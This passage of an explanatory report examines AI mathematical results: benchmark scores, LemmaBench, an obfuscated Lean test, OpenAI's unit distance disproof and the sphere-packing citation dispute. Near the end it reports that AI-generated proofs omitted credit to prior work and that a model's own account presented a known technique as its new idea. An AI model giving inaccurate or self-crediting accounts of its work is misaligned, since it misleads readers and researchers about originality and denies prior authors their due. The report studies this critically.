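Problem 5 is stronger evidence against copying. It concerns an equation for heat flow with random noise and an extra push that acts only where the temperature is exactly zero. The task was to decide whether the system can have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. The contributors had needed four to five weeks to prove that it cannot. ProofCouncil proved the same result differently, using a recent tool, the stochastic sewing lemma, to show that the push has a limited effect, and then following a classical argument. It also obtained a stronger intermediate result than the human proof did. All three referees rated the solution essentially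 flawless, and the verdict described it as novel. Most of the proof recombines known tools, but the estimate that controls the push is plausibly a new technique.

Williams told Castelvecchi that she thought the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature, either in subject or in the ideas they needed, but were not clearly harder than the others. Johannes Schmitt, a member of the ProofCouncil team, said that in some cases the systems needed one more unexpected idea, while in others they had the right plan but could not work out the details. Ten problems are too few to separate these explanations. If Williams is right, the systems depended on nearby published work even when they could not look up the exact answer.

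### The October 2026 scores

The June score of 6 out of 10 is outdated. First Proof (2026) reported on 14 October that ProofCouncil, rebuilt around newer models, had solved nine of ten new problems, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved seven without any surrounding system. Every problem was solved by at least one system.

| Round | Longest human proof | Public model used directly | Best result |
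|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 5 pages | 2 (GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Deep Think) | 6, one disputed (Aletheia, run by Google) |
| June 2026 | 8 pages | 5 (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro) | 6 (ProofCouncil) |
| October 2026 | 12 pages | 7 (GPT-6 Astra) | 9 (ProofCouncil) |

Each round used different problems, so the rise is only a rough measure of progress. Over the same period, the permitted length of the proofs increased and the cost fell. ProofCouncil's October run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36. First Proof describes ProofCouncil's nine as two more than in June, which appears to credit the system with the problem it lost to server errors.

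The October rules penalised wrong answers, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct. Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five problems and solved three, and an academic system called MerLean solved four. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists one entrant built on an open model, Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, and that entrant solved none of the problems.

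The leading models also cited the literature much better than in June, but the referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Readers who want to know how much of a correct proof is new still have to trace much of its background themselves.

Unpublished problems also work as a test only once. After the October solutions appeared, researchers ran another system, Ansatz, on the same ten problems without giving it the intended answers. A second language model compared Ansatz's results with the published answers but did not review the proofs. This test is much weaker than the original, and it will get weaker as new models train on the released solutions. First Proof plans its next set for January 2027.

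### LemmaBench: a fresh supply of lemmas

Writing and grading ten unpublished problems takes dozens of mathematicians several months. LemmaBench instead uses software to collect lemmas from papers that have just appeared online. The proofs are already public, but too recent to be in the training data of existing models.

A lemma often makes no sense outside its paper, because its symbols were defined earlier in the text. A language model therefore reads everything before the lemma and adds the missing definitions and assumptions. A further check removes statements that are still incomplete. The model under test then writes a proof, and a separate run of a language model judges it.

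| Source of the lemmas | Number tested | Best model | Proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last week of August 2025 | About 240 | GPT-5 | 12.3% |
| First week of February 2026 | 358 | GPT-5 | 29.6% |
| Last week of April 2026 | 120 | GPT-5.5 | 40.8% |

Peyronnet and colleagues read these figures as a sign of very fast progress, but the first increase is hard to attribute to better models, because GPT-5 is the best model in both rows, and the lemmas and the method of filtering them changed. The latest score predates GPT-6 Astra, so it is out of date as a measure of current models.

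The choice of judge affects the scores almost as much as the choice of model. GPT-5.5 accepted 40.8% of its own proofs in the April set, while DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the same proofs and Gemini 3.1 accepted 65.8%. The published scores use the strictest judge. In the first round, human mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs and confirmed between 67% and 83% of those the AI judges had accepted, depending on the model. The later rounds had no such review. First Proof has far fewer results, but they are more trustworthy because referees checked them.

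A lemma can also be new and very easy. One example in *LemmaBench* takes a function F for which F(x) always equals F(1/x), defines G(t) as F(eᵗ), and states that G(t) = G(−t). Since e⁻ᵗ is 1/eᵗ, the proof takes one line. A model that has never seen this lemma can prove it with only the definition and school algebra. Recent publication makes copying unlikely, but it doesn't guarantee that the proof needs an unfamiliar idea.

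*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on a random sample of open conjectures, which prevents anyone from selecting only the successes. As with the Erdős problems, however, a conjecture can still be listed as open long after someone has published the answer.

### Arithmetic with the names removed

The Natural Number Game teaches people to write proofs in Lean by building up arithmetic from a few axioms. Its theorems are elementary, and solutions are online. In *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, Li (2026) turned the game into a test, the Obfuscated Natural Number Game, by scrambling the names of every definition, operator, axiom and theorem.

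One of the first facts in such a theory is that 0 + a = a for every number a. This has to be proved, because the axioms only describe adding something on the right: a + 0 = a, and a + (the number after b) = the number after (a + b). In the renamed version, "wex" stands for zero, "tun(b)" for the number after b, and "glorp(a, b)" for a + b. The axioms become glorp(a, wex) = a and glorp(a, tun(b)) = tun(glorp(a, b)), and the task is to prove that glorp(wex, a) = a.

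1. When a is wex, the first axiom gives glorp(wex, wex) = wex.
2. Suppose that the claim holds for some b, so that glorp(wex, b) = b.
3. By the second axiom, glorp(wex, tun(b)) = tun(glorp(wex, b)), and by step 2 this equals tun(b). So the claim also holds for tun(b).
4. Every number comes from wex by applying tun repeatedly, so the claim holds for all of them.

A proof about glorp doesn't require knowing that glorp means addition, because each step depends only on the form of the axioms. Only the words differ from the original proof. A system that worked purely by deduction would therefore be right exactly as often after the renaming, while one that relied on having seen many proofs about "add" and "zero" should do worse.

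Li tested five models on 68 theorems at six levels of scrambling. The first level had no scrambling, the second gave each character less than a 2% chance of being replaced, and the sixth replaced every character. The program also inserted and deleted some characters. Each model attempted each theorem five times at each level, and Lean checked the proofs. The models could not use Mathlib or Lean's more powerful automatic tools, which might have done the reasoning for them.

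| Model | Effect on accuracy | Effect on response time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Significant fall (p = 0.024) | Significant rise (p = 0.0004) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Significant fall (p = 0.0001) | Significant rise (p < 0.0001) |
| GPT-5 | No significant change (p = 0.086) | Significant rise (p = 0.0001) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No significant change (p = 0.157) | Significant rise (p < 0.0001) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | No significant change (p = 0.308) | Significant rise (p < 0.0001) |

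The p-values measure how surprising the differences between levels would be if scrambling had no effect, not the size of any loss. The last three models in the table were trained to write out long working before answering, and Li concludes that they kept the same accuracy. That is a little too strong, because five runs per level could easily miss a modest loss, and GPT-5's p-value is not far from the usual threshold of 0.05. The data do show that these models were not simply matching familiar names, because a model that depended on the names would have failed badly when they disappeared.

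The longer response times are difficult to interpret. Li suggests that the models had to reconstruct the logical context without familiar names. People would slow down too, so the delay doesn't show that the models weren't reasoning. Random strings also tend to break into more tokens than ordinary words, which alone could lengthen the responses. Partial scrambling sometimes did more harm than complete scrambling, perhaps because half-recognisable names were misleading.

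All five models are now old, so their results do not show the limit of current systems. The theorems are also far easier than First Proof's problems. The main weakness of the design is that renaming leaves the structure of arithmetic intact, so a model could recognise the pattern and recall the usual proof. None of the models mentioned ordinary arithmetic in its answers, but a written answer may not show everything that influenced it.

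Li proposes new systems of axioms as a stricter test. Problem 7 in First Proof's June round came fairly close to this. Sucharit Sarkar and two colleagues had invented a family of shapes built from diagrams of arcs, and the question was whether each shape can be shrunk continuously to a point. Sarkar believed the definition was completely new. If so, no model could have recognised it under another name. He and his colleagues had spent two or three hours trying to prove a weaker property before they looked for a counterexample and found one at once. All four AI systems found counterexamples, and ProofCouncil showed that its counterexample was a sphere, which cannot shrink to a point. The systems had to work from a definition they had never seen, but once they understood it, they needed only standard topology.

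## The unit distance disproof, taken apart lemma by lemma

Unlike the First Proof problems, which had human solutions that the AI systems could not read, the planar unit distance problem had no human solution. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and on 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved his conjectured answer. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, nine mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) checked the proof, shortened it and traced its parts to earlier work. Each also added a comment, and they differ on how surprising the proof is.

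### Erdős's grid

A row of n points spaced one unit apart has n − 1 pairs at distance one, and a square grid with the same spacing has about 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. If the spacing is 1/5, two points are one unit apart when they are five steps apart along a row, or three steps across and four steps up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Counting both orders and all signs, 25 is a sum of two squares in 12 ways, so a point in the middle of the grid has 12 others at distance one. With a spacing of 1/√65 it has 16, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

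The larger number sometimes gives fewer pairs. For a 16 × 16 grid, Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* gives 976 pairs with a spacing of 1/5 and 912 with 1/√65. A step of three across and four up fits in 13 × 12 = 156 places, while a step of one across and eight up fits in only 15 × 8 = 120.

The counts 12 and 16 come from factorisation. The point a steps across and b steps up can be written as a + bi, where i² = −1, and its squared distance from zero is (a + bi)(a − bi). In these numbers, called the Gaussian integers, every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 splits into two mirror-image factors, as in 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a number whose squared distance from zero is 65, such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. There are four such products, and multiplying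 each by 1, −1, i or −i gives 16 points. Including the prime 17 gives 32 points at squared distance 1,105.

Each extra prime doubles the number of neighbours but also makes the steps longer, so the grid has to grow to hold them. Because each new prime is larger than the last, the grid has to grow by more for each doubling. With the best balance, Erdős obtained about n to the power 1 + c/log log n pairs, for some constant c. The c/log log n term shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that the exponent tends to 1.

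Erdős proved that the exponent is at most 3/2, and in 1984 Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter lowered this bound to 4/3, which is still the best known and far from the conjectured value. Most mathematicians nevertheless believed the conjecture, and Alon, Bucić and Sauermann had proved it for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane.

### A proof from a single prompt

OpenAI ran the model, which it had not trained specifically for mathematics, on a collection of Erdős problems. The company's write-up, *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* (2026), prints the prompt and the model's final answer. Another AI wrote the prompt, asking for a proof or a disproof without favouring either and ruling out partial progress. An AI grader rated the answer as very likely correct before any person studied it. People chose the problems, but the argument was complete before they checked it and later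 added references and explanations.

Understanding AI reports that the model solved the problem in about half of its attempts at the largest computing budget. That figure doesn't include failures on the other problems in the collection. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, shares Tao's concern about unreported failures.

### Growing the field instead of the primes

A number field is a system of numbers that starts with the fractions, adds some roots of polynomials, and includes everything you can make from them by ordinary arithmetic. Its degree is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers. Adding i gives a field of degree 2, because each number a + bi is specified by two fractions, a and b. Adding √5 as well gives degree 4.

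Erdős stayed in the field of degree 2 and used more and more primes, while the model fixed a set of primes and let the degree grow. Raising the degree helps because one ordinary prime can break into many factors in a larger field. For example, 101 factors into a single pair, (10 + i)(10 − i), in the Gaussian integers. If we add √5, 101 is also (11 + 2√5)(11 − 2√5), and each of these factors breaks in two using i, which makes two pairs.

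Alon and colleagues use a field that contains i and the square roots of 5, 13, 17, 21 and 33. The field has degree 64, and in it the prime 101 splits into 32 pairs of factors. Taking one factor from each pair gives 2³² choices, more than four billion, from one prime. Erdős would have needed 32 different primes to get as many choices.

Number theorists had already counted numbers of absolute value 1 in a fixed field, and had used fields of growing degree to build error-correcting codes and dense sphere packings. The coding and packing problems involve spaces of ever higher dimension, where such fields are a natural tool. But the unit distance problem is set in the plane, and the nine describe letting the degree grow there as a novel ingredient of the AI's proof.

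### The pigeonhole step

A complex number has absolute value 1 if it lies one unit from zero. Dividing any non-zero complex number by its mirror image across the real axis gives a number with absolute value 1. For example, (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5, which is the step of three across and four up in Erdős's grid with spacing 1/5. The proof needs a huge number of these values, all with the same denominator.

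In most larger fields, numbers can factor into primes in more than one way. Number theorists restore unique factorization by factoring ideals instead, which are certain sets of numbers that behave like whole numbers under multiplication. An ideal may not correspond to a single number, but ideals fall into a finite number of classes, and the ratio of two ideals in the same class always corresponds to one. The number of classes is called the class number, h.

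Suppose the field is formed by adding i to a real field of degree f, and t fixed primes split completely in it. These primes then give tf pairs of ideals.

1. Choose one ideal from each pair and multiply the choices together. There are 2ᵗᶠ possible products.
2. These products fall into only h classes, so at least one class contains 2ᵗᶠ/h of them or more. With 2³² products and 1,000 classes, for instance, some class would contain over four million.
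3. Pick one product in that class and divide every product in the class by it. Each ratio corresponds to a number.
4. Divide each of those numbers by its mirror image. The results are all different and have absolute value 1, with a common denominator that depends on the t primes and not on the degree.

If h is at most Hᶠ for some constant H, at least (2ᵗ/H)ᶠ numbers remain. This count grows exponentially with the degree if 2ᵗ is larger than H.

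Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar pigeonhole argument, following a suggestion by Philippe Michel and Kannan Soundararajan, to limit the size of part of the class group, the group that the ideal classes form. Their argument needed only one number, and the exact size of its denominator mattered. The unit distance proof needs exponentially many numbers and works with any fixed denominator, so nobody could have copied the lemma from their paper.

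### The window of points

The next step turns this supply into a finite set of points. Limiting the distance from zero isn't enough, because infinitely many numbers in the field with the right denominator lie within any given distance. For example, the powers of √5 − 2, which is about 0.236, are all whole-number combinations of 1 and √5, and they shrink towards zero.

The proof solves this by tracking several versions of each number. Replacing √5 with −√5 turns √5 − 2, about 0.236, into −√5 − 2, about −4.236, so a number that is small in one version is large in another. A field whose real part has degree f gives f such versions, and the proof treats them as the coordinates of a point in a higher-dimensional space. These points form a lattice, a regular grid with a minimum spacing, so only finitely many lie in a window where every coordinate has absolute value at most R.

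The numbers from the pigeonhole step have absolute value 1 in every version, because the equation "u times its mirror image equals 1" stays true when √5 becomes −√5. Adding one of them to a lattice point therefore moves the point by one unit in every coordinate. If R is large, most moves along any one coordinate stay within the window. An averaging argument then shows that some position of the window contains enough pairs of points that differ by one of these moves.

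The last step keeps only the first coordinate of each point. This leaves points in an ordinary plane, and each of those pairs is exactly one unit apart. No two points merge, because a number that is zero in one version is zero in all of them.

As the degree f rises, the number of points grows at most exponentially. The average number of neighbours at distance one also grows exponentially, but more slowly. Suppose that each increase of one in f multiplied the points by 1,000 and the neighbours by 2. Since 2 is about 1,000 to the power 0.1, n points would have about n to the power 1.1 pairs at distance one. An exponent that exceeds 1 by any fixed amount is enough to refute the conjecture.

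The advantage over a square grid appears only for enormous sets. Understanding AI shows a pattern of 1,345 points, built in a similar way, with 5,916 unit-distance pairs, fewer than the 7,632 in a square grid of 1,296 points.

### A tower that never ends

The argument still needs infinitely many fields, with the same t primes splitting completely in all of them and one constant H that works for all of their class numbers. A quantity called the discriminant controls the class number, but it often grows too quickly with the degree. An unramified extension avoids this problem because it is a larger field whose discriminant is only exponential in the degree. A class field tower is a chain of such extensions, each built on the one before.

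In 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich gave a criterion for when a tower goes on forever. The symmetries of the tower form a group with d generators and r relations, the equations that the generators satisfy. If r is at most d²/4, a group of the relevant kind is infinite, so the tower never ends.

Forcing a prime to split completely throughout the tower adds relations to the group. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had worked out how to choose the primes so that these relations remove no generators. In the example with 101, the group has five generators and at most six relations, including the one for 101. Since six is less than 5²/4 = 6.25, the tower is infinite.

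The model's own version is more complicated. It starts from ℓ auxiliary primes, which guarantee at least ℓ − 1 generators. The criterion then allows it to make roughly ℓ²/100 other primes split completely. The logarithm of H grows only like ℓ log ℓ, so 2ᵗ is bigger than H for large enough ℓ, which completes the proof.

This was the least original step. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already built towers in which infinitely many primes split completely, whereas the model controlled only finitely many. After reading the proof, Will Sawin of Princeton noticed that a single prime is enough if you also use its higher powers. In the model's final answer, the step appears as "a standard form of the Golod-Shafarevich argument", with no mention of Hajir, Maire or Ramakrishna.

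| Step | Closest earlier work | What the AI proof added |
|---|---|---|
| Fields of growing degree | Codes and sphere packings in high dimensions | Use in a problem about the plane |
| Pigeonhole | Ellenberg and Venkatesh | Exponentially many numbers instead of one |
| Window of points | Erdős's grid; lattices from class field towers | Moves of length 1 in every coordinate, then a projection to the plane |
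| Infinite tower | Golod and Shafarevich; Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna | Nothing essential |

Alon and colleagues call the pigeonhole and window lemmas the key novelty. Understanding AI concludes that the model "didn't pioneer any genuinely new techniques", whereas Arul Shankar, another of the nine, credits it with "original ingenious ideas". These judgements differ less than they seem to, because most of the components were known, but the nine found no earlier use of this combination to place points in a plane. The proof is therefore largely recombination, though the device that connects the known parts is plausibly new.

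### The size of the gain

OpenAI's proof shows that the exponent is above 1 for infinitely many n, but it does not give the size of the gain. The version by Alon and colleagues gives a gain of about 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. Within days, Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, raised it to 0.014114.

At a gain of 0.014114, doubling the average number of neighbours takes about 2 × 10²¹ times as many points. At the earlier gain, that factor has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Sawin got the improvement by tightening every step. He allowed more general lattices, replaced the class number with a smaller related quantity, and let the fixed primes split almost completely instead of completely, which leaves more room in the Golod–Shafarevich criterion.

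Others then searched for better choices of primes. *Optimizing explicit unit-distance lower-bound certificates* (Emmerich, 2026) used an evolutionary algorithm to reach an exponent of 1.0152 with one of Sawin's sets of primes unchanged, and 1.031 with a larger set. The online record table *Erdős unit distance exponent* lists 1.03583 by about 25 May, from work that combined human ideas with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Emmerich mentions posts from June that go beyond 1.036. Sawin also showed that this general method cannot get past about 1.243, so raising the lower bound to 4/3 would take a different idea.

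According to Smithsonian Magazine, Bloom, Sawin and their colleagues also used techniques similar to those in the construction to settle the sum-product conjecture, another of Erdős's problems. Bloom had already thought about it "quite a bit", and said that knowing something might be possible makes people try harder. The construction is more than a lucky arrangement of points, because experts could quickly reuse the argument behind it.

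### Why people had missed it

Noga Alon wrote that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, and that many excellent researchers had tried and failed. Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, thinks they mostly tried to prove the conjecture. To find the counterexample, in his view, a good mathematician would have had to meet four conditions:

1. spend serious time on the problem;
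2. try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős believed it;
3. expect enough from other number fields to explore them at length;
4. know enough class field theory to see that existing results supply the towers.

Sawin's comment explains why the third condition was hard to meet. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix one larger field and take more and more of its points. The number of useful primes then follows the same pattern in every field, and the calculation gives exactly Erdős's bound. Someone who tried fields of degree 4 and then degree 6 would have seen no improvement and no reason to expect any from degree 1,000. The result improves only if the degree grows while the size of the points stays bounded.

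Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had looked for a counterexample, using many fields of bounded degree. He had thought of increasing the degree but found it "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. There are many ways to set up the construction, with different sizes of prime and window, and it is hard to keep any intuition about them. He also warned that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

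Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI had asked to check the proof, was soon convinced and called it "quite clever and natural". It was the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself. He compared it to the rare short, clever arguments that have settled well-known problems. He gave two reasons such problems remain open, both of which apply here: specialists settle on a wrong belief, or the solution needs ideas from a field they don't know.

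Wood plays down the mathematical difficulty the most. She believes that if someone had assembled the same experts a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the AI's. But nobody had a reason to assemble them. Her claim can't be tested now, and she made it after seeing the answer, which is the situation Tsimerman warns about.

Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that several of the experts thought a proof of the conjecture would have been much richer mathematically than a counterexample. Bloom said his surprise faded a little when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and a little more when he saw that it generalised Erdős's own grid. The counterexample introduced no new geometric tools, but it did show that number theory is more useful for such problems than people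 had suspected.

### Missing citations and the model's working

Wood objected that the AI's paper did not cite closely related work. When a human author omits such a source, colleagues assume that the author didn't know it and had the idea independently, but that assumption is not safe for a model trained on the literature. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks the model's working probably shows that it used the papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna.

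A remark in OpenAI's write-up now credits Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna for the tower construction, but the reference list still has no entry for Ellenberg and Venkatesh. Without the experts' account of the history, a reader could easily have mistaken known steps for new ones.

The model's working offers some evidence of how it reached the proof. Shankar observed that most of it is attempts to build a counterexample. The model went through many different ideas quickly, and once it reached the crucial one, it developed the proof methodically. That looks like search followed by deduction, which is roughly what reasoning in the process sense would involve. However, Smithsonian Magazine notes that OpenAI published only a "rewritten summary" of the working, so outsiders cannot tell how closely it follows what the model generated.

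### Gowers's measure: how long a hint would an expert need?

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who leads a group on automatic theorem proving at Cambridge, at first thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. To make this difference more precise, he proposed measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest hint an expert would need to reconstruct it.

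The length of a hint is measured in bits, or yes-or-no choices. An expert without the hint can try all 2ᵏ possible hints of k bits. Gowers therefore suggests measuring a proof's difficulty as something like 2ᵏ + t, where t is the time the expert needs to reconstruct the proof after getting the hint. Suppose a proof would take a million hours with no hint and 100 hours with a 10-bit hint. Its difficulty is then 1,024 + 100 = 1,124, so the proof is much easier than you would guess from the million hours. With a 30-bit hint, the difficulty would be more than a billion even if the reconstruction took no time.

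Gowers imagines a book of hints in which common advice has a short code. For the unit distance problem he suggests three:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Generalise the best construction known so far.
3. Use fields of increasing degree, but keep the prime ideals bounded in size.

The first hint, to look for a disproof, could take a single bit, since the only alternative is to look for a proof. Gowers thinks it should count for more because it is surprising. Someone who gave the conjecture a 95% chance of being true would learn about 4.3 bits from hearing that it was false. The third hint came from Sawin, who thought it would help an expert a great deal but probably not make the rest a routine exercise.

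Gowers guesses that the complete set of hints is fairly short, since an expert could look up many of the remaining ideas. He suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of Erdős's related problem on distinct distances would need a much longer set, because it involved several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. If so, AI may have an advantage on proofs with short hints. A 20-bit hint allows about a million possibilities, which is far too many for one mathematician to explore but more manageable for software that can run many attempts at once.

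Gowers expected the second hint to take a mathematician a good way into the proof, but Sawin's calculation shows that the most natural generalisation leads straight back to Erdős's bound. A short hint can still point towards a dead end, so most of the information must be in the third hint.

In Wood's thought experiment, a group of number theorists looks for a counterexample to a conjecture in geometry. Choosing number theorists already reveals that the answer involves number theory, but Gowers's formula does not count that choice as part of the hint.

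The difficulty also depends on which expert, or which model, receives the hint. OpenAI's model needed no hint and succeeded about half the time at its largest budget. Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, got GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture with "a small hint". This supports Gowers's guess that the hint is short, but nobody can say how many bits it contained, because the article gives neither the hint's wording nor the number of attempts that failed without it.

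For now, the measure is a useful way to think about difficulty, but it does not produce scores. It also depends on expert judgement, unlike automatic measures of novelty. A better test would give graded hints to many models trained before the disproof appeared and record how often each model succeeds.

### A second route to the same idea: Stellar Colosseum

*Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, describes a system that runs many copies of a model to propose strategies, criticize them and combine what survives. It carries partial results and failed attempts from one round to the next. After the disproof was public, the team gave the system the unit distance problem, using Gemini 3.1 Pro with no internet access.

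After 15 rounds of exploration, the system produced a 22-page draft based on unramified towers and related number theory. Lin and colleagues say that the system independently arrived at the central architecture of OpenAI's solution. They describe the draft as "pursuing" an explicit gain in the exponent and do not report that anyone checked the draft. It is therefore much stronger evidence that the system found the approach than that it completed the proof.

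Turning off the internet does not rule out contamination, so the second success is independent only if the training data contained no account of the disproof. Both companies' models were probably trained on the original papers on towers, so a second success cannot show whether either model would have found the towers without those papers.

The researchers also knew a solution existed. Even if the prompt leaves this out, it can affect a run by giving people a reason to choose the problem and continue for 15 rounds. If the prompt asked for a counterexample, it also contained Gowers's first hint. The paper presents this run as a single case study and gives no count of other attempts at the problem.

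Even so, if the model had not seen the answer, the run makes it less likely that OpenAI's result depended on a rare stroke of luck. In that case, a different company's model reached the same idea through a longer process, using criticism and stored failures instead of a single answer. This fits Gowers's view that the necessary hint was short, and Tsimerman's view that AI systems have an advantage when a search is long and discouraging.

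## Correct results with uncredited sources: sphere packing and the Navier–Stokes dispute

The mathematicians who checked the unit distance proof traced most of its sources themselves. OpenAI's next release contained ten results, and this time the argument about sources was public.

The company published the results on 1 August 2026. They came from an internal version of Astra, the model it launched a month later as GPT-6 Astra.

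| Subject | What the model proved |
|---|---|
| Sphere packing | A tighter upper limit on how densely balls can fill high-dimensional space |
| Error-correcting codes | Tighter upper limits on how many codewords can stay a given distance apart |
| Non-sofic groups | Finite permutations cannot approximate every group |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | False: infinitely many different groups of the relevant kind share one von Neumann algebra |
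| Arithmetic circuits | Computing the permanent of a matrix takes more operations than anyone had shown |
| Quantum parallel repetition | Winning many copies of a hard two-player quantum game at once is exponentially unlikely |
| Closest vector problem | Finding even an approximately closest point of a lattice is hard |
| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | True: a convex shape in n dimensions whose centre of mass is its only interior grid point has volume at most (n + 1)ⁿ/n! |
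| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | The network size that forces a one-colour triangle grows faster than exponentially with the number of colours |
| Extremal graph theory | Two conjectures about how many links a network can have without containing certain patterns are false |

Staff used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and it then wrote a Lean version of each proof. OpenAI says the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that this figure covers all ten results but excludes model training and human work. The figure also excludes failed attempts. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI saying that the company tried other major problems without success.

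### The sphere-packing bound

The sphere-packing problem asks how much of space equal balls can fill without overlapping. Until 2016, nobody knew the exact answer in any dimension above three. Maryna Viazovska solved dimension 8 that year, and soon afterwards she and four colleagues solved dimension 24. According to Rutgers, two of the four were Henry Cohn of Microsoft Research and Stephen Miller, now at Yeshiva University.

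In other high dimensions, mathematicians can only prove upper limits on the density. A method usually named after Cohn and Noam Elkies proves such limits using a single function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which records how much of each possible wave f contains. The two must have the same positive value at zero, f must not be positive at distance r or more from zero, and f̂ must never be negative. *Some properties of optimal functions for sphere packing* (Cohn and Miller, 2016) gives a short proof of the limit for packings whose centres form a lattice.

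1. Scale the packing so that the closest centres are r apart and the balls have radius r/2. Put one centre at zero.
2. Add up the values of f at all the centres. Every centre except zero contributes nothing or a negative number, so the total is at most f(0).
3. By a classical formula of Poisson, the same total equals the sum of f̂ over a second lattice, divided by the volume V of space per ball. None of these terms is negative, so the total is at least f̂(0)/V.
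4. Since f(0) and f̂(0) are equal, V is at least 1. The balls therefore fill at most the volume of one ball of radius r/2.

A smaller r gives a better bound, but finding a suitable f is difficult. OpenAI's model proved that the best bound this method can give on the density, as the dimension d grows, is about 2 to the power −0.6044d. The previous record, from 1978, had an exponent of −0.5991d. Ignoring factors that grow more slowly, the new bound is about 40 times lower in 1,000 dimensions. Improving the exponent further would need a different method, not just a better choice of f.

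Cohn and four colleagues had already conjectured the number 0.6044 in 2020, and the model supplied the proof. Other researchers soon began to use the result. *Analysis of Conjectural Improvements to Minkowski's Lower Bound* (2026), for example, shows that an optimisation method from the study of disordered packings reaches the same rate.

### The step from 2016

A suitable f can be chosen to depend only on the distance x from zero. Its Mellin transform is M(z) = ∫ f(x)xᶻ⁻¹ dx, with x running from zero to infinity. The transform gives one weighted total of f for each exponent z.

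The Mellin transform is useful here because it turns the Fourier transform into a reflection, so a condition that involves both f and f̂ becomes a condition on one of them. The Mellin value of f̂ at z is a known multiple of the Mellin value of f at d − z. In 24 dimensions, for example, the value for f̂ at 10 is π²/30 times the value for f at 14.

Both halves of OpenAI's proof rely on this. The first half adjusts the Mellin transform of a bell curve until the resulting f satisfies the conditions with r almost as small as possible. The second half shows that no f can do better, because a better one would lead to a function with half of its total size inside a ball where the reflection formula allows only a tiny fraction.

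Cohn and Miller had already applied the Mellin transform to these functions in 2016. While looking for exact formulas in dimensions 8 and 24, they noticed that some of the transform's values appeared to be rational. The reference list of the sphere-packing chapter, as OpenAI released it on 1 August, does not include their paper. The chapter cites textbooks for the reflection formula.

Applying the transform to Cohn–Elkies functions was therefore not new, although using it to find the growth rate may have been. Miller's main complaint in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (2026) is that a companion document, in which the model explains how each proof came together, presents the transform as the first new idea in the work. He stopped reading after the second page, so his complaint does not establish where the other ideas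 came from.

### The misconduct charge and OpenAI's reply

In Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Miller said that the company was ignoring earlier work "in a deliberate way" and that this pointed to research misconduct. He does not dispute the theorem. In his statement, he calls the result impressive and takes it as proof of the model's "reasoning power". His charge is about credit, so someone can accept it and still believe that the model reasoned.

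An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. The company planned small updates to the paper. Miller wrote on 16 August that he had still received no reply himself.

The original press page said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". OpenAI changed this to say that each result solves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing problem. flyingpenguin's *ThanksNOTgiving*, a hostile blog post, points out that the page doesn't mention the change and that the paper now cites Cohn and Miller once, for a preliminary step. The word "preliminary" fits where the transform appears in the chapter, but it understates how much of the proof depends on it.

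Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the key step in the result on non-sofic groups combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. In his view, OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper, but the publicity left them out. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". This looks like recombination with proper citations, but the press page presented it as a breakthrough after years of stalemate.

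### What an uncredited match can mean

The Mellin step could have ended up in the proof without a citation in at least three ways. The model may have recalled the 2016 paper and not cited it, learned the idea in training without retaining its source, or derived the step independently. Independent derivation is quite possible, because the reflection formula is in textbooks and is a natural thing to try on a function that depends only on distance. The two papers define the transform in almost the same way, but any textbook would define it that way too.

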